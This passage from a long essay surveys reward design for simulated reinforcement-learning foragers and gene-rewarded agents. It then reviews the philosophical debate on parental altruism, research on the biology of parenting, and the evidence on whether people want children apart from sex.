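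| Fitness-only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The fitness-only forager typically ate about one worm and then got stuck. The best forager ate a worm about every 24 steps, because the reward for novelty kept it searching the corridors in turn. Taking an action it had not taken for ten steps gave it a reward of 0.89, six times the reward for eating a worm. Someone who inferred this forager's purpose from the sizes of its rewards would conclude that it was mainly to seek novelty, so the size of a reward is poor evidence of how directly the reward bears on fitness.

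### When the fitness-only reward is best

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that extra rewards help by making up for limits in the agent, and that they should stop helping when those limits are removed. They tested this by letting a forager see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst position in the corridors, it needs eight steps to reach and eat a worm. A forager that does not plan at all moves at random whatever its reward. With eight or more steps of planning, the fitness-only reward was optimal, so adding a reward for novelty did not help. In between, a reward for novelty did help, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

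Their other experiments gave foragers different limits:

- In the version with hidden worms, the novelty reward led to 0.0745 worms per step in the long run. A forager that could keep track of which corridors it had checked ate 0.1153, so the reward made up for much of the missing memory but not all of it.
- In another world, two squares in the middle form a dark room in which the forager cannot tell its position. The fitness-only forager kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting sometimes to come out on the other, and ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward penalised situations that the forager's model predicted badly, so it took the long way round and ate 0.0895.
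- In a standard test that other researchers had designed, the agent swings a two-jointed arm until the tip rises above a line. A reward for the height of the tip helped at every setting except the coarsest.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, likens the penalty for unpredictable places to anxiety. He also points out that if a designer could choose from all possible agents, the best one using the designer's own reward would already reach the highest possible score, so no other reward could improve on it. Samuelson and Swinkels describe the counterpart in economics, an animal that processes its information flawlessly and so needs no pleasure in food.

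A short life also limits a forager. Sorg simulated a world with worms in one corner and fish in another. Each worm the forager eats adds 0.04 to its score and each fish adds 1, but to catch a fish it must carry a worm to the pond without eating it. The forager took about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. In lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it had time to learn but too little time left to benefit. The best reward for those lives strongly favoured worms and penalised fish, reversing the order in the score. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward favoured fish and penalised eating worms, so that worms did not distract the forager on its way to the pond. With rewards that kept the order in the score, the forager did not switch to fish until lives reached 40,000 steps. Sorg allowed those rewards to shift up or down by a constant, so slow exploration at the start does not explain the whole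 difference.

Even an agent that would eventually find the best behaviour can gain from rewards for things other than fitness. Singh and colleagues accept that a fitness-only reward would lead to fitness-maximising behaviour given enough time, an unchanging world and a learning method certain to find that behaviour. But fitness is counted over the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning, so learning quickly usually matters more than what it would eventually learn.

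The researchers chose which features each reward could depend on. A reward for opening boxes could win because the state of the boxes was one of those features, and Sorg and colleagues included novelty because they expected it to help. The simulations cannot show which indirect rewards would evolve if nobody chose the features. The gaps in score don't carry over to animals either, because they depend on how badly a fitness-only learner does in a particular grid. In the worm corridors, even random movement did 56 times better than that learner. The foragers also live alone, so the experiments provide no evidence about motives such as status, whose value depends on what others do.

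### What a fitness-only forager learns to value

A fitness-only forager in the food-and-water world can still learn to visit the water. Once it finds that it can eat after drinking, its estimate of the value of drinking rises, and water becomes a secondary reward. A well-trained fitness-only forager can then look like a forager with a built-in thirst penalty, because both walk back and forth between water and food, and one has to change the simulated world to tell them apart.

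If the food disappears for good, the fitness-only forager receives the same reward whatever it does. Its estimates gradually become equal, and it no longer has a reason to go to the water. The forager with the best reward goes to the water and stays there, because it loses 0.01 per step when it is not thirsty and 0.05 when it is. These penalties stay the same even though drinking no longer helps it eat.

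Suppose instead that the food remains and thirst no longer prevents eating. Both foragers now end up beside the food. A drink saves the second forager about 0.4 in thirst penalties, or 0.04 per step for ten steps. To get the drink, it must walk for at least ten steps, enough time to eat five or more meals worth at least 0.5 each. It still has a built-in reward for avoiding thirst, but the reward is too small to make it leave the food.

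Singh and colleagues ran neither of these changes, but the outcomes follow from their published values if the forager has time to relearn. The closest they came to a test was the forager that opened empty boxes for 10,000 steps. The two cases qualify the claim that less direct motives prevail. A built-in reward remains when its link to fitness breaks, but whether it still controls behaviour depends on its size and on what else is available. A person might likewise keep an inherited taste for something but rarely act on it.

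### Rewarding copies of genes

In all the foraging worlds the score is food, which Singh and colleagues treat as a stand-in for reproduction. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, made genetic success itself the reward. At each step, agent *i* receives

*r*ᵢ = Σⱼ *k*(*i*, *j*),

where the sum covers every living agent, including *i* itself, and *k*(*i*, *j*) is the share of genes that *i* and *j* have in common. An agent with one living relative that shares half its genes, and no other relatives, receives 1.5. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later copies counting less. The training program estimates this final reward from the prospects of the agent's surviving relatives.

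The agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, which starts with five founders that share no genes. Each agent eats one unit of food per step, lives for up to 50 steps and can attack its neighbours. An agent that kills another takes half of the victim's food. In the simpler version, each child is an exact genetic copy of its one parent.

The agents' behaviour changed in four stages during training. First they learned to survive, and they attacked everyone they met. Then they gathered enough food to reproduce, which put more relatives next to each other, and violence within families peaked. In the third stage they began to spare their relatives, and average lifespan was at its longest. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed their stored food to agents that could still have young. To test whether this last behaviour helped, Abrantes and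 colleagues blocked attacks within one family. The family became smaller than it was when they allowed the attacks. Before the fourth stage, blocking attacks had made the family larger.

In a second version, each child receives a random half of its 32 genes from each of two parents. Training again improved the survival of the founders' genes. Fertile agents learned to gather in one part of the map, where they could find mates.

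Of the simulated agents, these are the closest to Yudkowsky's imaginary creature that cares only about inclusive fitness. They sacrificed themselves for relatives without any separate reward for kindness or for the company of kin. But the experiment made this easier in several ways. Agents never had to choose to reproduce, because a fertile agent with enough food gave birth as soon as it had an empty square beside it and, in the two-parent version, another fertile agent next to it. They also didn't have to identify their relatives, because the simulation gave each agent its degree of relatedness to every agent it could see. The simulation also counted the gene copies, which no animal has an organ to do.

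Even with that help, the researchers sometimes replaced the count of gene copies with the amount of food that an agent and its relatives had just collected, to speed up training. A family that forages badly takes a while to starve, so its gene count falls well after its mistakes, whereas the food it collects falls at once. The four stages were clearest with this food-based reward. They also appeared with the gene count alone, but the families took longer to learn and progressed less steadily.

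The most important difference from the earlier foragers is how long the learning lasts. Each of Singh and colleagues' foragers started with almost no knowledge and had one lifetime to learn. Abrantes and colleagues trained the same few neural networks over many lives, in 400 simulated worlds at a time, and every newborn agent started with what its predecessors had learned. Learning slowly from a reward is much less of a disadvantage when each generation keeps what earlier ones learned.

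## Caring for one's own child

Care for a child already born, as distinct from the wish for a child, is the human motive closest to reproduction. Most parents feed, guard and teach their children for well over a decade. They do so without a readout of how closely others are related to them, which Abrantes and colleagues gave to simulated agents rewarded for copies of their genes. Philosophers have asked whether parents want their child's welfare for its own sake or only because they feel bad when the child is in trouble. Psychologists and biologists have studied what leads a parent to care for one child rather than another.

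### Two designs for a caring parent

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson took up the philosophers' question in their book *Unto Others* (1998). They defended psychological altruism, the view that people want the welfare of some other people for its own sake. Their main opponent is the hedonist, who holds that people want only pleasure and freedom from pain for their own sake, and that every other desire is instrumental. (Philosophers call a desire held for its own sake "ultimate", which has nothing to do with the ultimate explanations of biology.)

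Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, defines evolutionary altruism as behaviour that lowers an organism's own inclusive fitness and raises another's. A mother who nurses her baby out of concern for it is an altruist only in the psychological sense, since nursing normally raises her inclusive fitness. This makes parental care a convenient case, because natural selection almost certainly shaped it and one can discuss it without first settling whether evolutionary altruism exists.

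In Sober and Wilson's direct design, parents want their children to do well and want this for its own sake. In the indirect design, parents want only pleasure and the absence of pain, but they feel good when they believe their children are doing well and bad when they believe the opposite. A pluralist design combines the two.

Sober and Wilson call a desire direct if a person wants something for its own sake, and indirect if the person wants it only as a means to something else. The distinction doesn't depend on how closely the desire is related to reproduction. A king who wants a son only to secure his throne has an indirect desire for a son, while a woman who listens to music for its own sake has a direct desire.

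Sober and Wilson judged the designs by availability, energy efficiency and reliability. Selection can only spread a design that some ancestor already had. It tends to favour a design that takes fewer resources to build and run and that produces care more dependably, since parents who fail to provide care may never have grandchildren. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think the direct design was less available or less efficient, so they based their case for it on reliability.

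In Yudkowsky's history of the brain, rewards guided animals long before reasoning did. This doesn't favour the indirect design, because an animal can learn from reward to answer a cry without wanting reward. A parent in the indirect design has to want pleasure itself and believe that helping the child will bring it, which takes at least as much thought as wanting the child to be well.

### The extra step in the indirect design

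Stich describes how each design would work when a child has a fever. In the direct design, the mother believes that her child needs help and concludes that calling a doctor is the best way to help. She wants to do whatever will help her child most, so she wants to call the doctor, and she does.

The indirect design keeps all these steps, but she wants to help her child only because she wants to feel as good as possible. Stich describes two versions. In one, she believes that she will feel bad later if she doesn't help. In the other, the fever already makes her feel bad, she recognises the feeling and its cause, and she believes that helping will end it.

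A mother may call the doctor about her child's fever because she wants the child to get well for the child's own sake, or only because she wants to stop worrying. The call itself reveals little about which motive she has. If she wanted only relief, she should accept a pill that would end her worry and leave the fever untreated, provided it were less trouble than calling the doctor. Most parents would presumably refuse, but a hedonist can reply that the very thought of taking the pill makes them feel worse. Sober and Wilson hoped that evolution could provide evidence where cases like this do not.

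### The reliability arguments and Stich's replies

Sober and Wilson begin their case against the indirect design with the link between belief and feeling. A father might sometimes believe that his daughter is ill but feel no distress. The direct design would still move him to help, because it doesn't depend on his feeling distress.

Stich replies that selection has relied on such links many times. It produced fear, for example, when it could have given animals a desire, held for its own sake, to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. Anger and disgust are similar cases. Sober and Wilson would have to explain why parental care is different, and Stich finds no explanation in their book.

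The example of fear shows that feelings help to produce protective behaviour, but not that people protect themselves to stop feeling afraid. A man who jumps out of the way of a lorry wants to avoid the lorry. Fear may have caused that desire without being what the desire is about. In the same way, distress at a baby's cry could cause a parent to want the baby to be well, for the baby's sake. Stich's reply therefore defeats the argument that selection would have avoided links through feeling, but those links do little to support hedonism.

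Sober and Wilson also suggest that the indirect design takes some "tricky engineering", because the pleasure of seeing one's children thrive has to exceed the pleasure of chocolate ice cream or a massage. Stich answers that fear needed the same engineering, and selection produced it. The sight of a tiger has to frighten a walker far more than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. He also reports the philosopher Edouard Machery's point that parents with the direct design want many other things for their own sake too, so selection would have had to make the desire for the child's welfare usually prevail over them. Because a direct desire doesn't automatically take priority, researchers have to measure how well care competes with food or drugs.

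Neither argument applies to the version of hedonism in which the parent acts to avoid feeling bad later. In that version, she must expect future distress, but the child's trouble need not distress her now.

Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both kinds of motive would be more reliable than one who wanted only pleasure, much as a spacecraft is safer with a backup system. If each motive alone produced help 95 times out of 100, and they failed independently, both would fail only once in 400 times. Stich accepts that backups improve reliability but points out that they have drawbacks. People have one heart and one liver, and engineers left some crucial systems on the space shuttle *Columbia* without a backup. Sober and Wilson do not show that the benefits of a second motive would have outweighed its drawbacks. Both motives also depend on the belief that the child needs help, so a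 parent who fails to notice the fever gains nothing from having both.

### When helping does not make the parent feel better

Stich takes the remaining argument much more seriously. Suppose a mother with the indirect design spends night after night comforting a baby who goes on crying, and feels worse each morning. Sober and Wilson say that if she cares for the baby only as a means to pleasure, she should become less inclined to do it, because instrumental desires tend to fade when experience shows that satisfying them does not bring the expected result.

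Stich first corrects a detail, noting that what the mother learns depends on how she explains her disappointment. If she decides that rocking was the wrong remedy, she may try feeding, and she will still believe that helping her baby makes her feel better. But evidence, even misleading evidence, could undermine that belief, and so could a theory she picked up from someone else. If she lost the belief, she would stop caring for the baby except by accident. This would be far worse than an occasional failure to feel distress, and a parent who wants the child's welfare for its own sake does not face this danger. Stich calls the argument powerful and original.

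Stich answers that the connection between helping and feeling better may not be an ordinary belief. Ordinary beliefs respond to almost anything else a person believes. The mind also seems to contain states that work like beliefs in some kinds of reasoning but are very hard to revise and usually hidden from introspection. Stich calls these sub-doxastic states, meaning states below the level of belief. On Noam Chomsky's theory, for example, speakers follow grammatical rules stored in their minds, and they can be completely mistaken about those rules without speaking any differently. Another example is the assumptions about physical objects that, according to the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, people are born with. These assumptions still affect how people perform in experiments after they have learned theories that contradict them.

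If a mother's mind stores the connection between helping and feeling better in this way, no number of bad nights will remove it. On Stich's account, her desire to help is still instrumental, but it is as secure as a desire held for its own sake. Selection would then not favor the direct design for its reliability. Sober and Wilson said such a parent would have to be under an unalterable illusion. Stich accepts something close to this, and adds that a representation can help an organism reproduce without being strictly true.

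This answer saves the indirect design by making it behave almost exactly like the direct one. An instrumental desire usually fades once it stops being useful, but this one does not. It is still instrumental only because of a state that the mother can neither notice nor correct. Whether she is really a hedonist matters to the philosophical dispute, but much less to how reliably evolution could give her a motive to care for her child.

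Schulz (2011), in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, defends Sober and Wilson's original case. He argues that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and that the others are too weak to support all of his conclusions. Stich does claim more than he has shown in at least one place. He establishes that selection could have produced an indirect design as reliable as the direct one, and he infers that Sober and Wilson's analysis provides no evidence for altruism. But they called their case provisional, and an argument can make a conclusion more likely without ruling out every alternative. How much more likely their argument makes altruism depends on how easily a fixed connection between helping and feeling better could have evolved, compared with a direct desire for the child's welfare. Stich says only that selection often reuses the same solutions, which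 makes the possibility worth taking seriously but doesn't establish how probable it is.

### Desires that come from a community

In a later paper, *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich (2016) questions whether biology alone could explain psychological altruism even if it exists. He has doubts about the psychologist Daniel Batson's dozens of experiments on helping but grants, for the sake of argument, that they show real altruism. All of the participants were American and nearly all were college students, a group whose psychology is often unusual by world standards, so altruism might be common in some cultures and rare in others.

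Stich describes how a desire could outlast the belief that produced it. A girl obeys her community's moral rules because she believes that God will punish her otherwise. As an adult she no longer believes this, but she still wants to follow some of the rules, now for their own sake. Such changes should be common unless the mind records why each desire began and deletes the desire when the reason goes. The philosopher Chandra Sripada has proposed a more specific mechanism, in which people have evolved to pick up the rules of their community and to want to follow them for their own sake. What the rules require would depend on local history, and in a community with rules about helping, people would become altruists.

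Stich allows that a parent's concern for their own child may be an exception that is "hardwired" and can be explained by biology alone. Still, both processes could add to parental care. Someone who takes in an orphaned nephew out of duty may, a few years later, simply want the boy to be happy.

### The cues that parents respond to

Parents cannot see which children share their genes, so their care depends on cues that usually accompany kinship. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed out the warbler's own eggs, because the chick is in the nest and its begging prompts feeding.

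Looking after a baby seems to be one important cue for human parents. Abraham, Hendler and colleagues (2014), in *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, studied three groups totaling 89 parents who were raising their first child: mothers who did most of the care, fathers who helped a female partner, and gay fathers who did most of the care. The researchers observed how the parents behaved with their infants, measured their oxytocin (a hormone involved in birth, nursing and social bonds), and scanned their brains while they watched videos of parents with infants.

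*Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role*, a 2022 review, summarises the results. The gay fathers' amygdala, a region that helps to register what is emotionally important, was as active as the mothers'. Their superior temporal sulcus, which helps people to interpret what others are doing, was as active as that of the fathers who helped a partner. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on infant care had a stronger connection between the two regions. Abraham and colleagues found no difference between the biological and adoptive gay fathers in behaviour, oxytocin or brain activity.

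That comparison comes closest to testing whether genetic relatedness matters to the parent, but with so few parents, the study could have missed a modest difference. People who adopt have also usually gone to great trouble to become parents. The link with time spent on care could run in either direction, since fathers who respond strongly to babies may choose to spend more time with them.

Mothers show more activity in several brain regions in response to their own baby than to an unknown one, according to the 2025 review *A Call to Integrate Measures of Environmental Context*. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (2026) describes a similar result in fathers. But the same fathers' responses to photographs of their infant and of their partner differed significantly in only one region, the precuneus. A man's partner is not normally his relative, so much of his response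 to his baby may be a response to someone familiar and loved. The same review describes an experiment with parents in same-sex and different-sex couples, which found no difference between mothers and fathers in how strongly infants' faces drew their attention.

### Pregnancy and fatherhood

Pregnancy is a different kind of cue, and for nearly all of human history it was almost perfectly reliable, because a woman who gave birth to a baby was its genetic mother. In *Pregnancy entails a U-shaped trajectory in human brain structure linked to hormones*, Servin-Barthet, Martínez-García and colleagues (2025) followed 127 women through a first pregnancy and compared them with 20 women whose female partners were pregnant and 32 women who had no children and no plans for any. They scanned the women's brains before conception, during pregnancy, and one and six months after the birth.

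The review *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* (2025) reports that grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, shrank considerably during pregnancy and partly recovered afterwards. This happened only in the women who were pregnant, and it followed changes in their oestrogen levels. Servin-Barthet and colleagues also linked the changes to the mothers' attachment to their babies. The pregnant women's female partners also had a new baby at home but did not show these changes, so pregnancy does something to the brain that living with a baby does not. Abraham and colleagues' study of fathers nevertheless suggests that a parent can become deeply involved without pregnancy. Nothing in the hormonal explanation requires the child to share the mother's genes, so it could also apply to a woman who carries a donor's egg.

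Men's hormones also change, sometimes before the child is born. *Is paternal oxytocin an oxymoron?* (2022) describes a study of 29 expectant fathers in which testosterone fell during their partners' pregnancies. The men with larger falls were more involved in housework and infant care. *Neurobiological Correlates of Fatherhood During the Postpartum Period*, a 2022 review, reports that testosterone begins to recover soon after the birth. In one group of fathers, the average level in saliva rose about 15%, from 82 picograms per millilitre on the day of the birth to 94 on the second day. Fathers whose levels were still low on the second day reported doing more bathing, laundry and other care about 16 weeks later.

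A common interpretation is that lower testosterone shifts a man's effort from seeking mates to caring for his children and his relationship. If so, hormones help set the balance between two competing motives. *Testosterone Levels, Challenging Parenting Behavior, and Protective Parenting Behavior* (2026) found that fathers with less testosterone in their hair responded more sensitively to their infants. That result came from exploratory analyses, and earlier findings are mixed. The design also could not show whether testosterone affected parenting or the reverse.

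An experiment can separate cause from effect by giving some fathers more contact with their babies. Witte, de Moor and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of a Baby Carrier Intervention on Fathers’ Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 41 first-time fathers to carry their infants in a soft carrier for at least six hours a week for three weeks, and another 39 to use a baby seat. When the babies were about eight months old, the two groups of fathers did not differ in sensitivity, involvement, or levels of oxytocin or the stress hormone cortisol. The fathers with the seats even reported spending more time with their babies than before.

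The carrier added as little as 18 hours of close contact in total, and the comparison group also had their babies nearby, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of spending months as the main carer. It does count against the idea that a little physical closeness is enough to change a father lastingly. The evidence that caring for a child shapes fathers' brains and hormones is still mostly correlational.

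### Care that depends on circumstances

A mother who cared for every newborn, whatever the circumstances, would not always leave the most descendants. Suppose a baby born in a famine has a 20% chance of surviving if its mother nurses it, but nursing it prevents a later pregnancy whose child would have a 60% chance. She would leave more surviving children on average by giving up the first baby. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mother Nature* (1999) that human mothers' commitment to a newborn depends on conditions, including how much help they can expect from others.

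Evidence for this view is hard to interpret, because a mother who gives her baby less may want it to do well just as much but have less to give. Neglect during a famine does not show that her motive is weaker. Better evidence would come from mothers with similar food, health and time who differed only in the help they expected later. Even if commitment varies as Hrdy proposed, the mother need not calculate anything about descendants. Exhaustion, fear or the absence of her family could weaken the attachment directly.

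### How close the motive comes to the target

Adoption is better evidence of what parents want than a warbler's care for a cuckoo chick is of what warblers want. The warbler may be unable to tell the chick from its own, so its behaviour is compatible with a motive to care only for its own young. An adoptive father knows that his daughter carries none of his genes. If he were motivated by the welfare of his genetic offspring, he would then have no reason to care for her. His motive concerns this particular child, and he became attached to her through cues that did not depend on any belief about genes.

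The same holds for parents whose children are genetically theirs. Suppose a couple learn that their only son, aged twelve, will never be able to have children. Keeping him alive now does much less for their inclusive fitness, since he can contribute to it only by helping other relatives. They may grieve over the grandchildren they will not have, but it would be very strange if they stopped caring whether he was in pain. In the past, children's welfare was linked closely enough to their later reproduction that selection favoured parents who wanted their children to fare well, whether or not those parents thought about grandchildren.

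## Sex and the wish for a child after contraception

Parents can care only for a child who already exists. For most of human history, a couple who enjoyed sex would usually have a child sooner or later, whether or not either partner wanted one. Contraception changed this, which is why writers on AI so often use it as an example. A couple can now have sex for twenty years without a birth, and if they want a child they have to take some step, even if only stopping the pill.

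Contraception works as a natural experiment because it separates two causes of births that researchers could not have separated themselves. If people wanted only sex and were ready to love whatever child arrived, the only births left would be accidents and those that parents wanted for some further reason, such as an heir or help in old age. If people also want children for their own sake, they should go on having them deliberately. Many couples do stop using contraception in order to conceive, so something other than the desire for sex now leads to births, but it is harder to tell whether this is a separate evolved motive.

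The spread of contraception is an imperfect experiment because nobody assigned it at random, and schooling, paid work and child survival were changing at the same time. Couples also had older ways to prevent births, such as abstinence and withdrawal, so sex never led to births automatically.

### Why wanting sex could once have been enough

The anthropologist Daniel Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, estimated how many conceptions men would have caused without contraception. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, gives the formula behind such estimates. For a man with one partner, the chance of a conception over some period is

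1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

where *p* is the chance of conception each time they have sex and *k* is the number of times. For a man with several partners, one works out the chance for each and adds them up.

Kanazawa's examples correspond to a *p* of about 3%. At that rate, a couple who have sex once a week have a 78% chance of conceiving within a year and about a 95% chance within two, whether or not either of them wants a baby. Kanazawa concludes that ancestral men who behaved as though sex were the final goal would have had children anyway.

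The University of Melbourne's *Maternal instinct and biology* extends the argument to women. On this view, evolution made people want sex, not babies, and the instinct to nurture a baby is distinct from any longing to have one. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a similar hypothesis, called adaptive lag, that selection never shaped human minds to choose the best family size because sex and reproduction were linked until modern contraception separated them.

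A separate wish for a child might have added little to the number of births. Like the pleasure of eating in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, it could matter only where it changed a decision, and a couple who were going to have sex anyway had few other decisions to make about having a child. The timing of pregnancy also depended partly on the woman's physical condition. Rotkirch (2026) points out in *Think about it all the time* that a woman with very little body fat stops menstruating, so she is less likely to become pregnant when she cannot feed herself.

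But weak selection can still have large effects. A woman who wanted a child might have taken a partner sooner, abstained less or weaned an older child earlier. Suppose that a heritable wish for children raised the number of surviving offspring by only 1%. After 500 generations, or roughly 12,500 years, the ratio of people with the wish to people without it would be about 145 times what it was at the start. That assumes the wish never reduced the number of surviving children, which is doubtful, since a mother who had her next baby too soon might have lost the one she was nursing. A wish for a child could therefore have evolved alongside sexual desire, but it would probably depend on circumstances.

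Kanazawa also argues, less convincingly, that men have difficulty distinguishing sex with contraception from sex without it, because their brains evolved when no such distinction existed. But a man who buys condoms to avoid having a child still wants sex even though he understands the distinction.

### High-status men have more sex but not more children

Kanazawa notes that wealthy and powerful men in many earlier societies had more wives and more children than poor men. In industrial societies this relationship had largely disappeared by the late twentieth century. High status might have stopped bringing men more sex, or more sex might have stopped bringing them more children. To find out which, Pérusse asked French-speaking men in Quebec about their sex lives as well as their children.

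According to Kanazawa's account of Pérusse's study, the sample had 433 members. After allowing for age, a man's status had a correlation of 0.00 with his number of children and 0.16 with his estimated conceptions, so status accounted for less than 3% of the differences between men in estimated conceptions. Among unmarried men in their thirties, the correlation with conceptions was 0.63, or about 40% of the differences. Pérusse's own summary reports that status accounted for "as much as 62%", but this is an upper figure, and readers can learn little from it about the whole sample.

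Kanazawa disputes Pérusse's claim that the sample was representative, because Pérusse found the men through acquaintances of students at two universities, and some of his analyses used groups of only 8 or 14 people. Kanazawa therefore repeated the test with seven waves of the General Social Survey, a large national survey of American adults, from 1988 to 1996. He used income in place of status and controlled for age, race, religion and marital status.

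Among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes reported more sexual partners since age 18 and more frequent sex in the past year. Unmarried men with higher incomes also reported more partners in the past five years, while unmarried women's incomes made no difference. The effect for unmarried men was small, at 0.09 on a scale where 1 would mean that partners rose in step with income. In a separate sample of 12,084 men, the correlation between income and number of children was about −0.02.

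Both authors infer that high-status men would still have more children if contraception and monogamy did not prevent it. This assumes that people would have the same sex lives without contraception. A woman who is willing to sleep with a man she has just met might not be if there were a 3% chance of pregnancy each time. The formula also counts conceptions rather than surviving children, so it leaves out much of the harm a father's absence might have done to them.

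A zero correlation between status and births is also compatible with a strong wish for children. With reliable contraception, the number of children depends largely on how many a couple decides to have. Pérusse's result suggests that this number did not rise with status, even though the amount of sex did. If every man in the sample had strongly wanted exactly two children and had them, births would not have risen with status either.

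Later studies cast doubt on how general the zero result is. Fieder (2022) reports that in several recent studies men with higher incomes had more children, as did higher-income women in younger generations. He considers it an unsupported assumption that people in industrial societies behave against their reproductive interests. Marriage may explain part of the pattern in men, since richer men in Kanazawa's own data were much less likely to have never married, and married men have more opportunity to become fathers. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* finds that the relationship between wealth and fertility is complex, and concludes that explaining it requires evolved desires, trade-offs between costs and benefits, and social norms.

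These studies show that status can still lead to more sex when it no longer leads to more births, as one would expect if men sought sex for its own sake. But none of the studies included questions about what men wanted. To learn whether people also have a separate wish for a child, researchers have to ask them about it or try to change it.

### Longing for a baby

"Baby fever" is the popular name for a strong physical and emotional desire to have a baby. Brase and Brase (2012), in *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, studied it in 337 undergraduates and 853 people recruited online. They asked how often people desired various things, including a baby, sex, money and fame. Women wanted a baby more often than men did, and this difference was not just part of a difference in general sexual desire.

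Kansas State University's *Ga ga for goo goo* (2011), a press release about the research, adds that women wanted a child more often than they wanted sex, while men wanted sex more often than a child. The women's answers are hard to reconcile with the view that the wish for children is only a weak addition to the sex drive. They also count against the forum commenter's claim that comfort, curiosity and status almost always overwhelm any motive concerning children. But participants reported how often they felt each desire, not what they would give up to satisfy it.

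Brase and Brase considered three explanations:

- On the social view, people want babies because their society teaches them that they should, and women especially learn this as part of their role.
- On the by-product view, people evolved to look after babies, and the sight of somebody else's baby sets off this tenderness and makes them want one of their own.
- On the adaptationist view, the longing is an emotional signal that this could be a good time to have a child.

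To find out what the longing for a baby depends on, they wrote the *Attitude towards Babies Scale*, a questionnaire of 24 statements that people rate by how much they agree. The answers fell into three groups. The first concerned pleasant contact, such as cuddling babies or looking at their clothes. The second concerned crying, tantrums and dirty nappies, and the third concerned what people would give up in education, career, money and social life to have a child. Some people scored high on both the pleasant and the unpleasant statements, and felt torn.

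Gary Brase said that neither gender roles nor misplaced tenderness received much support as the main cause, and that the longing was something more fundamental. The questionnaire does not really establish this. Factor analysis, the method behind the three groups, shows which answers tend to go together, but not what caused them. The by-product view predicts that cuddling a baby makes people want one, but this would also fit the adaptationist view, since babies nearby may have been a sign that conditions were good enough to raise one.

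Varying the circumstances would better separate the two explanations. Tenderness alone should make a cute baby as tempting to a woman with no help and little food as to one with plenty of both, whereas a signal about timing should be stronger in the second woman. Live Science reports some evidence of this kind from Gary Brase, who found that women wanted a child less often as they grew older and as they had children, while men tended to want one more often with age. The decline after having children fits a signal about timing, but it fits parents' ordinary tiredness equally well.

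### What sets the longing off

Rotkirch, a Finnish population researcher, also favours an evolutionary explanation. She argues that young women's bodies and minds evolved to respond to cues about when to have a child, including their peers' example, help from relatives and how much their society respects mothers. In the Finnish Family Barometer, a repeated survey, about one in seven people aged 20 to 59 said they first felt baby fever when they fell in love or were in a steady relationship. About as many said they first felt it when a friend or relative had a baby. Men feel it too, and *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation* (Rotkirch, Basten and colleagues, 2012) focuses on them because women tend to dominate discussions of it.

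Most people in the Finnish survey said instead that the longing began in their youth, in no particular situation, or when they were already trying for a pregnancy. The last answer supports an objection from the psychologist Jacky Boivin, whom Hot Air quotes in *It's okay if you don't have baby fever* (2021). She argues that broodiness results from wanting a child and not being able to have one, rather than causing the wish. On her account, a couple calmly decide that they would like a child, and the yearning begins only after months without a pregnancy.

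Boivin's account cannot explain why somebody longed for a baby at fifteen, before trying to have one, though it may well be right about many other people. It also suggests that studies of baby fever may miss much of the wish for a child, because people who quickly get the child they want may never feel the fever.

In four experiments, Nelson-Coffey and Cavanaugh (2022), in *Baby fever*, randomly assigned 1,093 childless people aged 18 to 35 to see either images of parents with children or other images. Those who saw happy parents and children reported a greater desire for children, and the effect remained three days later in the one study with a follow-up. The University of British Columbia's press release, *Baby fever* (2022), gives the difference as 22% compared with neutral images. Unpleasant images of parents and children did not reduce the desire.

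Nelson-Coffey and Cavanaugh found that the images worked by increasing empathic feelings. This suggests that tenderness towards a child can lead to a wish to have one, as the by-product view holds. The result is also compatible with the view that the wish evolved as a signal, because a signal would also have to work through some feeling. The experiments provide stronger evidence that the wish can change than they do for any account of its origin. They also measured what people said they wanted, and someone who reports a stronger wish for a child may still not have one years later.

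Other attempts to change the wish for a child have been less successful. Virgo (2015) tried to influence people's reproductive motivation with experimental prompts and found no significant effect on men. Reminders of illness had no effect on anyone, although people in poorer health and poorer places often have children at different ages from others. Virgo suggests that deprivation may influence the timing of births in some other way, or that the prompts had unintended effects.

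Some evidence concerns births instead of feelings. Rotkirch describes a study of Finnish parents born between 1960 and 1980, based on whole-population records. People who had lost a parent or sibling had their first child earlier, and people who stood to lose more income by becoming parents had theirs later. Rotkirch and her co-authors had predicted the first result because a death in the family may be a sign that life is short, or that relatives will not be there to help. Their data could not separate these explanations. The result also cannot show that the bereaved wanted a child more, since a death can bring an inheritance and make a family home available.

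McAllister, Pepper and colleagues (2016), in *The evolved psychological mechanisms of fertility motivation*, reviewed the research and found it fragmented. Most studies could show only correlations, such as the one between poverty and early births. They call for more experiments and for more work outside rich Western countries. They describe the psychology behind people's decisions to have children as poorly understood, although their title treats the mechanisms as evolved.

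Their caution seems right. People do report a wish for a child that differs from sexual desire, and it responds to babies, partners and circumstances. But researchers have not shown that selection favoured this wish as such. *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also leaves the question open, suggesting that wanting children might be a separate drive, a side effect of the drive to protect children one already has, or something people pick up from watching others have them. The essay adds that if it is a side effect, people are lucky to have it, because otherwise condoms would have led to extinction.

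### Why men do not queue to donate sperm

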